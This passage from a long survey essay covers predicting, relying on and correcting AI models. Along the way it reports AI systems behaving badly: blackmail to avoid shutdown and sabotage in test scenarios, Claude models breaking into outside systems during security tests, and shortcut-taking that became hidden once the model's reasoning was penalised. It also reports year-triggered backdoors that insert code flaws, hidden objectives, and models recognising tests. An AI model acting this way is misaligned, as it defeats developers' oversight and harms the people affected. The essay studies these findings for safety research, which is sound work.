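About 8% of participants scored 80% or more on prediction even though their description had little or nothing to do with the rule. Two people with the pronoun algorithm were almost perfect because they gave lower ranks to posts from 15 to 17 days earlier, and age happened to correlate with pronouns in that collection of posts. A counterfactual test that changed only a post's date would have revealed their mistake. Popowski and colleagues add that noticing an algorithm's errors is a different task from predicting what it will do, and people can even find errors harder to notice in a clearer model.

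*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a task where general knowledge was useless. Its 200 participants saw wavy lines with random bumps. Each line also contained a peak or a valley, similar in size to the bumps, that determined its class. Colouring marked the part of the line that a simulated AI had supposedly used. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's verdict on 20 new lines. Their average accuracy was 69% when all of the colouring was in the right place, and 54% when only 70% of the colouring was.

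The 69% average combines one group that did very well and another that was close to guessing. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct colouring, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 lines right. Only 12 of those 23 could say what pattern the AI used, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as evidence of understanding, not as the whole of it. Participants' own opinions were even less useful. In the group with the least accurate colouring, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored only about 53%.

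### When language models explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words, so people do not have to learn to read a heatmap. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, the answer from GPT-4 (by then an old model) and a follow-up question. Participants predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer, then after seeing it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

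Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people. That seems generous, because a gain of two points among 28 people could easily be luck, while the rise in confidence is large. Explanations worked best when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. When the follow-up overturned an assumption in the original question, people were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, which is worse than tossing a coin. Some people abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail. This fits Chen and colleagues' earlier finding, reported in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, that how convincing a model's explanations are does not correlate with how well they help people predict the model.

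The results look much better when other models do the predicting. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 30 points and of a stronger one by about 15. But on the questions people also answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a person.

Mayne and colleagues used five models as predictors to test explanations from 18 models, including some of the predictors, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Every model's explanations improved predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalising. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not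 intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

An explanation can also improve predictions by making the question easier, without revealing much about the model. A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested models on questions about short passages. When a model reasoned step by step before answering, its reasoning improved predictions of its other answers by 18 to 24 points. Justifications it wrote after answering added less than five. But Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage.

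Mayne and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained. They take the other tenth as evidence that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an advantage and found none. The researchers started with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained two small models to predict whether edits like this would change their own behaviour, and used the same kind of data to train each to predict the other. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves.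 This does not flatly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who tested written explanations from mostly larger models without any special training.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity. None made the predictor more accurate than it was when it read only the conversation, although similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers had planted odd behaviour in the model. When the team trained models to write explanations instead of yes-or-no predictions, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

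As they point out, anyone with access to the model could just try the edited prompt. Experiments of this kind can only test predictions that the experimenter can check, and those are the predictions people need least. A release committee, for instance, would like to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test, and there may be no clean edit to the prompt that would show this.

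### Whether prediction is enough

Suppose the hiring system's application form has ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications, and Sam, the auditor, has a table of the system's decision on each. He can predict every decision, including counterfactual ones, so his kappa is 1. But unless he looks for patterns in the table, he cannot say that the system penalises career gaps, or guess what would happen if the developer added an eleventh question. Perfect prediction is therefore not enough for understanding, though Sam could still answer some questions about fairness by counting rows.

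Such a table, like memorised answers, is possible only for a small system. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words, too many to list. Anyone who predicts a language model well over a wide range of new inputs must therefore have found some regularity in it, though it may be an accidental one, like the age of the posts.

The person might also get the predictions from a second opaque model. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment shows that this is possible, since one small network learned to forecast another. A company could use such a forecaster to look for dangerous requests, but it would then have two models it could not understand, and it could tell where the forecaster would go wrong only by checking it against the original.

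The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagine an oracle that always predicts correctly without showing how. They deny that it would count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp where the predictions come from. Chirimuuta (2018) takes up the example in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* and argues that neuroscience already faces this problem, with opaque networks that predict neural firing better than older, more intelligible models do. But de Regt's own criterion, anticipating what follows from a theory without the full derivation, is also a kind of prediction. The oracle is therefore a good objection to counting predictions as understanding when people merely read them off, but a much weaker one when people can make the predictions themselves.

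Babylonian astronomers did make their own predictions. They knew that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years, and used such cycles to forecast when eclipses were possible. This doesn't require knowing that the Earth's shadow darkens the Moon. They did understand something, since they had found a real pattern that held for new cases. But they could not have used the cycle to explain why there isn't an eclipse at every full moon, or to work out what would happen if the Moon's orbit were not tilted. A hiring manager with two years' experience of the ranking may be in much the same position, and may predict it very well until the developer updates the model.

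### Whether prediction is necessary

A programmer may know every rule in a chess program she wrote, including how it looks ahead and how it scores a position, and still be unable to predict its moves, because it examines millions of positions and she can examine perhaps a few dozen. If she could reliably predict its moves, she could play as well as it does. It would be strange to say that she doesn't understand a program she can explain line by line.

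*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* discusses a similar case, a chess program that chooses moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and distinguishes two standards. Under "decision simulatability", a person can step through the procedure and arrive at the same output. Under "theory simulatability", they could do so from memory after studying the algorithm for a few hours, given enough time and blank paper. The person who wrote the chess program meets the second standard. Nobody meets it for a large neural network, because they would have to remember the weights. Both verdicts are sensible, but someone who meets the standard might still need a thousand years to work out a move, which is too slow for a decision that has to be made today.

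The author can predict other things today, though. She knows that the program will take an undefended queen if nothing bad follows within the moves it examines, that it may fall into a trap just beyond those moves, and that it will probably beat her. If she could predict nothing of this sort, it would be hard to believe that she understood the program. So understanding seems to require some predictions, though not necessarily of exact outputs.

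Someone who fully understands a fair lottery machine can predict how often each ball will come out, but not which one will come out next. Language models usually choose their words partly at random too. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer of one model, Qwen3-32B, would reach a normalised gain of only 78%. A fair test for such a model would include predicting how often it gives an answer, as well as which answer it gives next.

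People can also know a rule and fail to apply it. When the colouring in Baer and colleagues' experiment was 85% correct, 17 participants named the right pattern, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 lines correctly. The colouring may have pointed them to slightly the wrong place, or they may have received too much credit for briefly mentioning "peaks". If they did know the rule, they could have explained the AI to someone else, but anyone who needed accurate predictions would have done better to ask a participant who predicted well despite describing the pattern wrongly.

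## Judging when a model can be relied on

A person who can predict a model's answer may still not know whether the answer is right. A patient might know from experience that a chatbot always gives the same maximum dose for a painkiller, but not know whether that dose is safe. People can also often spot a wrong answer they could not have predicted, because checking an answer tends to be easier than producing it. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute or two, but solving one takes much longer.

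Assessing a model can mean telling its good outputs from its bad ones, or judging how reliable it is overall. A hiring manager who knows that a model ranks applicants correctly nine times in ten may not know which rankings are wrong. A colleague may spot most of the wrong rankings but not know how common they are. The manager mainly needs to judge single outputs. A company deciding whether to release a language model has to judge the whole model, because nobody will check most of its answers.

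### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experimental studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and favour a stricter definition, in which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system does not meet that standard, even if the results are good, because they are merely complying.

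Judged by right calls alone, a doctor who accepts all of a model's verdicts can score better than one who catches most of its mistakes. Suppose a model classifies 100 scans by whether they show a tumour, and it is right about 90 of them. A doctor can accept each verdict, or reject it and send the scan to a specialist. One doctor accepts every verdict without looking at the scans, and so makes the right call 90 times. Another rejects 8 of the 10 wrong verdicts but also 12 of the 90 right ones, and so makes the right call 8 + 78 = 86 times.

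But a wrongful rejection only wastes some of the specialist's time, while a missed error may leave a tumour untreated. If a missed error costs ten times as much, the doctors compare as follows, with a third who sends every scan to the specialist:

| Doctor | Errors missed | Right verdicts rejected | Right calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 × 10 + 0 = 100 |
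| Judges each verdict | 2 | 12 | 86 | 2 × 10 + 12 = 32 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 × 10 + 90 = 90 |

The doctor who judges each verdict is now by far the best. If a missed error is c times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the total harm is 10c from accepting every verdict, 2c + 12 from judging each one, and 90 from sending every scan to the specialist. Judging each verdict therefore does the least harm when c is between 1.5 and 39. Below 1.5 it is better to accept everything, and above 39 it is better to send every scan to the specialist. The ranking depends on the decision, even though the second doctor's ability to spot errors stays the same.

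A low cost does not prove that ability, because rejecting every scan takes no insight and still costs less here than accepting every scan. A better check is to compare the second doctor with someone who rejects 20 scans at random. The doctor caught eight of the ten errors, while random rejection would catch two on average.

Experimenters also have to distinguish relying on a model from happening to agree with it. A doctor who agrees with the model's verdict may have reached the same conclusion without it. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't show whether they rely on it. They can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust one that they have no choice but to use.

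### Whether clearer models help people catch errors

Showing people how a model works can improve simulatability, their ability to predict its output, while making them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw the model's workings and others saw only its answers. Those who saw the workings of a model with just two inputs were better at predicting its answers, but seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

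Explanations of single outputs have a mixed record too. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes many experiments in which explanations failed to help people rely on a model appropriately, or made their reliance worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues still wrote in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

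When explanations improve people's performance, it does not necessarily mean that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. If a model is usually right, anything that makes people more inclined to agree with it will raise their scores. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain must therefore have come from people accepting correct advice more often. That is still a benefit, since *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance.

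*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations did help people reject wrong advice. A plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations make an answer easier to check. If an AI adds up a restaurant bill and lists the items, a diner can see that the wine is missing. If it marks the part of a scan that most affected its conclusion, a patient still cannot tell whether the conclusion is right, though a radiologist might. On this view, an explanation helps a person assess an answer when it gives them something they can check, even if they don't understand the model.

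### Learning from experience

People might also learn when to rely on a model just by using it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The model's answers had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others.

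When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. With feedback, people mostly started out trusting and lost trust in bad models, rather than starting out wary and gaining trust in good ones.

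The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, on which students in an earlier trial had scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The participants therefore had little knowledge to check the model's answers against, and a physicist would presumably have done better on the physics questions. But people often consult an AI model because they don't know the answer.

Useful feedback can be scarce outside the laboratory. The hiring manager eventually learns how well the people hired perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the system rejects good applicants with career gaps, the manager could use it for ten years without seeing one of these mistakes. This is a problem for any company or law that relies on a human overseer to catch a system's errors.

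Whether a model can be relied on also depends on how people use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a study in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that the researchers had supplied with plausible falsehoods. People who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the step of understanding the task, and some accepted falsehoods after hesitating over them. Less reliant people read the task carefully and looked up specific passages. These careful habits don't require knowing how a language model works, but the study doesn't show that teaching them would help, because careful readers may also have known more.

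### What testing can show

Someone who cannot judge a model's outputs as they arrive can test it beforehand and count the failures. Suppose a company runs n independent tests and finds none. The failure rate, p, might still be above zero, because a model that fails once in a thousand cases will usually pass ten tests. The chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

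(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

When a company tests a model and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate above which the company would have had less than a 5% chance of that result. The limit is 1% after 300 tests without a failure, and 0.1% after 3,000. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, a failure rate of 0.1% means a thousand failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

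The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure. If it catches only eight failures in ten, as the doctor who judged each verdict did, it has to raise the limit from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. People may catch a much smaller share of subtle failures, such as a persuasive argument with a false premise, and that share is hard to measure.

The most important assumption is that use resembles the tests. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A company could have run 3,000 coding tests with the earlier date, found no flaws, and put the limit on the flaw rate at 0.1%. That limit would have been correct for prompts dated 2023, but a year later the model might have inserted flaws in nearly all the code it wrote.

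Tests can be unrepresentative even when nobody has planted a trigger. Barez and colleagues point out that test questions may have appeared in the training data, so the model has in effect seen the answers. Two models can also give the same outputs on every test while one of them uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere. And if a model keeps learning after its release, the results describe an earlier version of it. More tests of the same kind would not solve any of these problems, because 3/n shrinks as tests are added even if they are unrepresentative.

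### Relying on a record without insight

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that scientists can be justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, even if no human could check every step. Their signs of reliability include a history of success, checks of the software against the theory and the world, tests of whether the results survive small changes, and expert knowledge, so a high score alone would not be enough.

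In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a related view against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who argues that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of opaque AI. Peters replies that human minds are opaque too, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. For example, a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can cite features of the scan, her training and her record, but she can't fully explain what happened in her brain, and irrelevant details may have influenced her without her knowing.

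Peters does not think a good record is enough, though, and objects to Koskinen's reading him that way. He also wants developers to involve scientific experts in the design, to monitor and constrain the model, and to provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what it does. His comparison with people is a good argument against demanding full transparency, but a less convincing reason to trust a neural network as much as a neuroradiologist with the same score. Hospitals have much less experience with the errors of a new network than with those of tired or hurried doctors.

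A model's good record can hide a flaw. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a team that trained several kinds of model on the same pneumonia patients' records. The neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers found the flaw because another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was to send pneumonia patients with asthma home. The model had treated asthma as a sign of low risk because patients with asthma had received extra care. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern.

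More testing on those records would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the records had done well, so the model's prediction for each of them would have counted as correct. The prediction would have become false only when the hospital acted on it and withdrew the care that had made it true.

A defender of reliability can fairly answer that this was simply a bad test, and that Durán and Formanek's list includes expert knowledge, which caught the error. The doctors needed to know about asthma and to see a rule they could compare with what they knew, but they didn't need to understand the neural networks. They had to see the rule because nothing in the scores would have led them to look for it.

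Adrian Thompson's circuit, which Nautilus also describes, had a different kind of hidden flaw. In 1996 Thompson used software to design an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart, and after thousands of rounds of trial and error it did so almost perfectly. Some of its components were not connected to the rest, yet the circuit could not work without them. Thompson eventually found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. It failed when he copied the design to another batch of components, or even when the temperature changed. The circuit's good results were real, but Thompson could not have said which conditions they depended on until he took it apart.

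Both cases suggest that a track record is enough when conditions stay the same and somebody would notice a failure. When conditions may change, people need some idea of what the track record depends on, though they may need to understand far less than the whole model.

Part of the judgement can also be automated. Orgad and colleagues describe methods that estimate from a model's internal activity how likely it is to be wrong, so that a company can pass doubtful cases to another system or a person. Someone who follows these estimates could rely on the model appropriately without understanding it. They would then be relying on the estimates' track record, which may also have been good only under certain conditions.

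### Searching for hidden flaws

Testing a model for a known kind of failure is easier than searching for one nobody has described. Researchers can measure how well investigators do the harder task by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Later that year Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents, which succeeded in a minority of attempts.

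These exercises are useful because somebody knows the answer, so a team that reports "nothing found" can be proved wrong. With only four teams, though, the exercise is weak evidence of how much each kind of access helped. The teams also knew there was something to find, unlike an auditor with an ordinary model. A planted flaw may also be easier to detect than one that training produced by accident. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, got no benefit on natural quirks from the kind of tools that had worked on planted ones.

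In practice, a search can miss things because some records were overlooked. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material for an outside evaluator, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which the models also had internet access.

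Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the search's accuracy. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that misses a quarter of them would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and one that misses half would about 6% of the time. Because a Claude model did the reviewing, a blind spot it shared with the models under investigation could also affect both the behaviour and the search.

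The same company, Anthropic, had to make a broader judgement in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Part of the report concerns misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Either would make experience with earlier models a worse guide.

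In October 2026 METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

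Judging that a model can be relied on can require little understanding of it. A person can judge that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe without knowing what it would try to do if it were stronger. That is a good reason to rely on the model now, but it gives no assurance about a more capable successor, even one that passes the same tests.

The reviewers also depended on the company for their evidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed an argument about the models without examining the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

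In November, METR separately assessed the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, this time with much more non-public data (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

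## Changing a model's behaviour on purpose

Someone who finds a fault in a model will usually want to correct it. Intervening means working back from the desired result to a change that would produce it, which can be harder than prediction. Suppose the hiring system's form has ten yes-or-no questions. A consultant predicting April's result has to consider only one application, but April has to find different answers that would get her an interview. There are 10 ways to change one answer and 45 ways to change two, and she could not honestly make most of those changes.

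With a complete table of decisions like Sam's, she could look for an acceptance near her own row. So for a very small system, anyone who can predict everything can also intervene. But nobody can make such a table of all the ways to alter a network's billions of weights.

### Changing the input and changing the model

April can change only the model's input, which is her application. Rewriting it doesn't change the model or anyone else's result. A developer who edits or retrains the model changes how it processes every later application. April needs to know which of her answers matter, and she might learn this from a consultant who has never seen the system's code. She probably gets one attempt, whereas the developer can first test a change on thousands of old applications.

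April and the company may also want different things. If the system favours the word "led", April can improve her rank by replacing "worked on" with "led". This intervention succeeds for her but makes the ranking slightly worse for the company.

Developers can change a language model's behaviour in several ways. They can write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which changes the input even though it affects all users. They can "steer" the model by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. Or they can change the weights, either by editing a few of them directly or by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

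Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" more narrowly, for a temporary change in one situation, and calls a lasting change to the system "reconfiguration". In one example, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the ground around a tree, and the driver can take the wheel without knowing anything about the parking algorithm. But Herrmann thinks the driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the car was never able to recognise such ground. Taking the wheel works in both cases, but cleaning the camera will help next time only if dirt was the problem.

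### Success without understanding

People often change things successfully without understanding them. Doctors used aspirin for seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. A developer can likewise retrain a neural network without understanding it, because retraining requires only examples of the wanted behaviour and a way to score the results.

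AI can now do much of this work too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reduced all ten of the failures it was asked to fix in other models, without making those models less capable. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods, trained models with them and repeated the process. A process like this can find a remedy even if nobody knows why it works, though some of Claude's proposals may have rested on real insight. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the ten successes are little evidence either way.

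Trial and error is more powerful than it may seem. Suppose a developer tries changes at random, and each has a 5% chance of fixing a fault. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If the developer reports only the attempt that worked, it will look like the work of someone who knew what was wrong.

### Four stricter conditions

A successful change is better evidence that a developer understands a model if she could not easily have made it without that understanding. Random attempts sometimes work, so she should predict the effect and its rough size beforehand. Crude changes can also work, so the effect should be specific to the problem. For example, raising every applicant's score by eight points would raise the scores of people with career gaps without improving their ranks. She should also foresee the side effects, because someone who knows what a part does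 should know what else depends on it. Her method should also do better than one that uses no insight into the model, because otherwise the insight may have contributed nothing.

Suppose the hiring system scores applicants out of 100 and marks them down for career gaps. The developer thinks she has found the internal part responsible, and that it also responds, more weakly, to a string of short jobs. Before disconnecting it, she writes down how she expects each group's average score to change. Meanwhile, a colleague who knows nothing about the system's parts spends the same time and money retraining a copy on examples with corrected scores.

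| Applicants | Her prediction | After her edit | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a career gap | +8 | +7.5 | +8 |
| With several short jobs but no gap | +2 | +2.3 | −3 |
| With neither | 0 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

Retraining did slightly better on career gaps alone, but it unexpectedly penalised people with short jobs. Her edit hardly affected the people it was not meant to affect, and she foresaw the exception. She would still need to look at individual applicants, because an average change near zero can hide large rises and falls. Herrmann describes a similar precaution at an industrial plant, where an operator, before raising the threshold for a pump warning, checks against the system's records whether it would still have given the correct warnings.

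If the retraining had worked just as well as the edit, her predictions would still be good evidence that she understood the part. A watchmaker who can repair an old watch understands it even if a new one would be cheaper. Comparing the edit with a blind method therefore tests whether the understanding was useful, and this matters most when success is the only evidence of understanding. Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability research by the actions it makes possible. Their checklist includes beating prompting and fine-tuning and leaving the model's other abilities intact. It does not include predicting the effect, which makes sense if the aim is a useful tool.

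The conditions should also require that the prediction concern a change nobody has already tried many times. A doctor in 1950 could predict that aspirin would lower a fever and might upset the stomach without knowing how it worked, because thousands of patients had already taken it. Once researchers knew that aspirin blocks prostaglandins and that prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, they could expect a new drug that blocked them in the same way to irritate the stomach too.

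### Finding a fact and editing it

An experiment from 2023 showed that knowing where a neural network stores a fact does not necessarily tell researchers which part to change to edit that fact. Researchers had a method called causal tracing for finding where a language model stores a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. They disrupted the model's processing of the words "Eiffel Tower" until it stopped answering "Paris", then restored the original internal activity in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Other researchers could rewrite weights so that the model would put the tower in Rome.

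In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success fact by fact and found almost no relationship. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best where the tracing signal was strongest. But edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did.

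Tracing may still have given the right location. A letter to April may pass through a central sorting office and then a local one, and somebody could redirect it at either. Redirecting it successfully at the local office doesn't show that the central office played no part. Similarly, the place where a model retrieves a fact may not be the place where the fact is easiest to override. But a successful edit to the layer that tracing pointed to doesn't prove that the fact was stored there.

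The model in the main experiments was small by current standards, and editing methods have changed since. Orgad and colleagues count several of these methods among the field's concrete, well-tested results. The methods can be useful even though the original reason for choosing where to edit doesn't explain why they work.

### Steering compared with simply asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model's internal activity with methods that use no insight into how the model works. It asked two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model to follow instructions while bringing in a given concept. Some methods steered the model's internal activity towards the concept, while others asked for it in the prompt or fine-tuned the model. Another language model scored whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it read fluently.

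Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Some steering methods did poorly, including those using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate patterns, or "features", that people can try to interpret. But simple methods that read the internal activity did best at detecting whether a concept was present in a text. Being able to read a signal inside a model evidently doesn't mean one can use it to control the model.

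Prompting is hard to beat because companies train language models at great expense to follow instructions. Altering a model's internal activity was therefore unlikely to be a better way to make it mention a subject than asking it to. AxBench was still a fair test of the claim that these methods gave better control, and its results counted against that claim.

Later work has found part of the reason. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish features that respond to something in the input from features that have a recognisable effect on the output. The same feature seldom does both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well and could compete with methods that learn from labelled examples. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) included preliminary work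 on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model. This comes closer to meeting the stricter conditions, since a researcher would have a reason to expect a feature to work before trying it.

Steering may also be more useful when instructing the model won't work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's attempt to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising that it was being tested. Telling a model "this is not a test" is a poor alternative because it may itself suggest a test. But the result of steering is harder to check, because worse behaviour could mean that researchers have removed the model's awareness of the test or that they have damaged something else, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

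### A penalty with the wrong effect

A change can also have a large effect on what developers measure while making the real problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to get a good score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for such shortcuts.

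Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the grader, these words stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

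A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% could be. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs did, to 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the unmentioned ones quadrupled. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. The signs are an imperfect measure of shortcuts, so the exact numbers in the table are unreliable, but the word count would still have been misleading unless the real total had fallen a lot.

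*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Researchers had already warned that such penalties could teach models to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. They could foresee this side effect without knowing which internal parts would change, because they understood that training rewards whatever avoids the penalty.

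### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Developers cannot train it on every situation it will meet, so success depends on whether the training carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using three tests with fictional scenarios in which the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame somebody for a crime.

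Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples very similar to the tests, in all of which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits, so the test results alone would have made the problem look closer to solved than it was. The researchers call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

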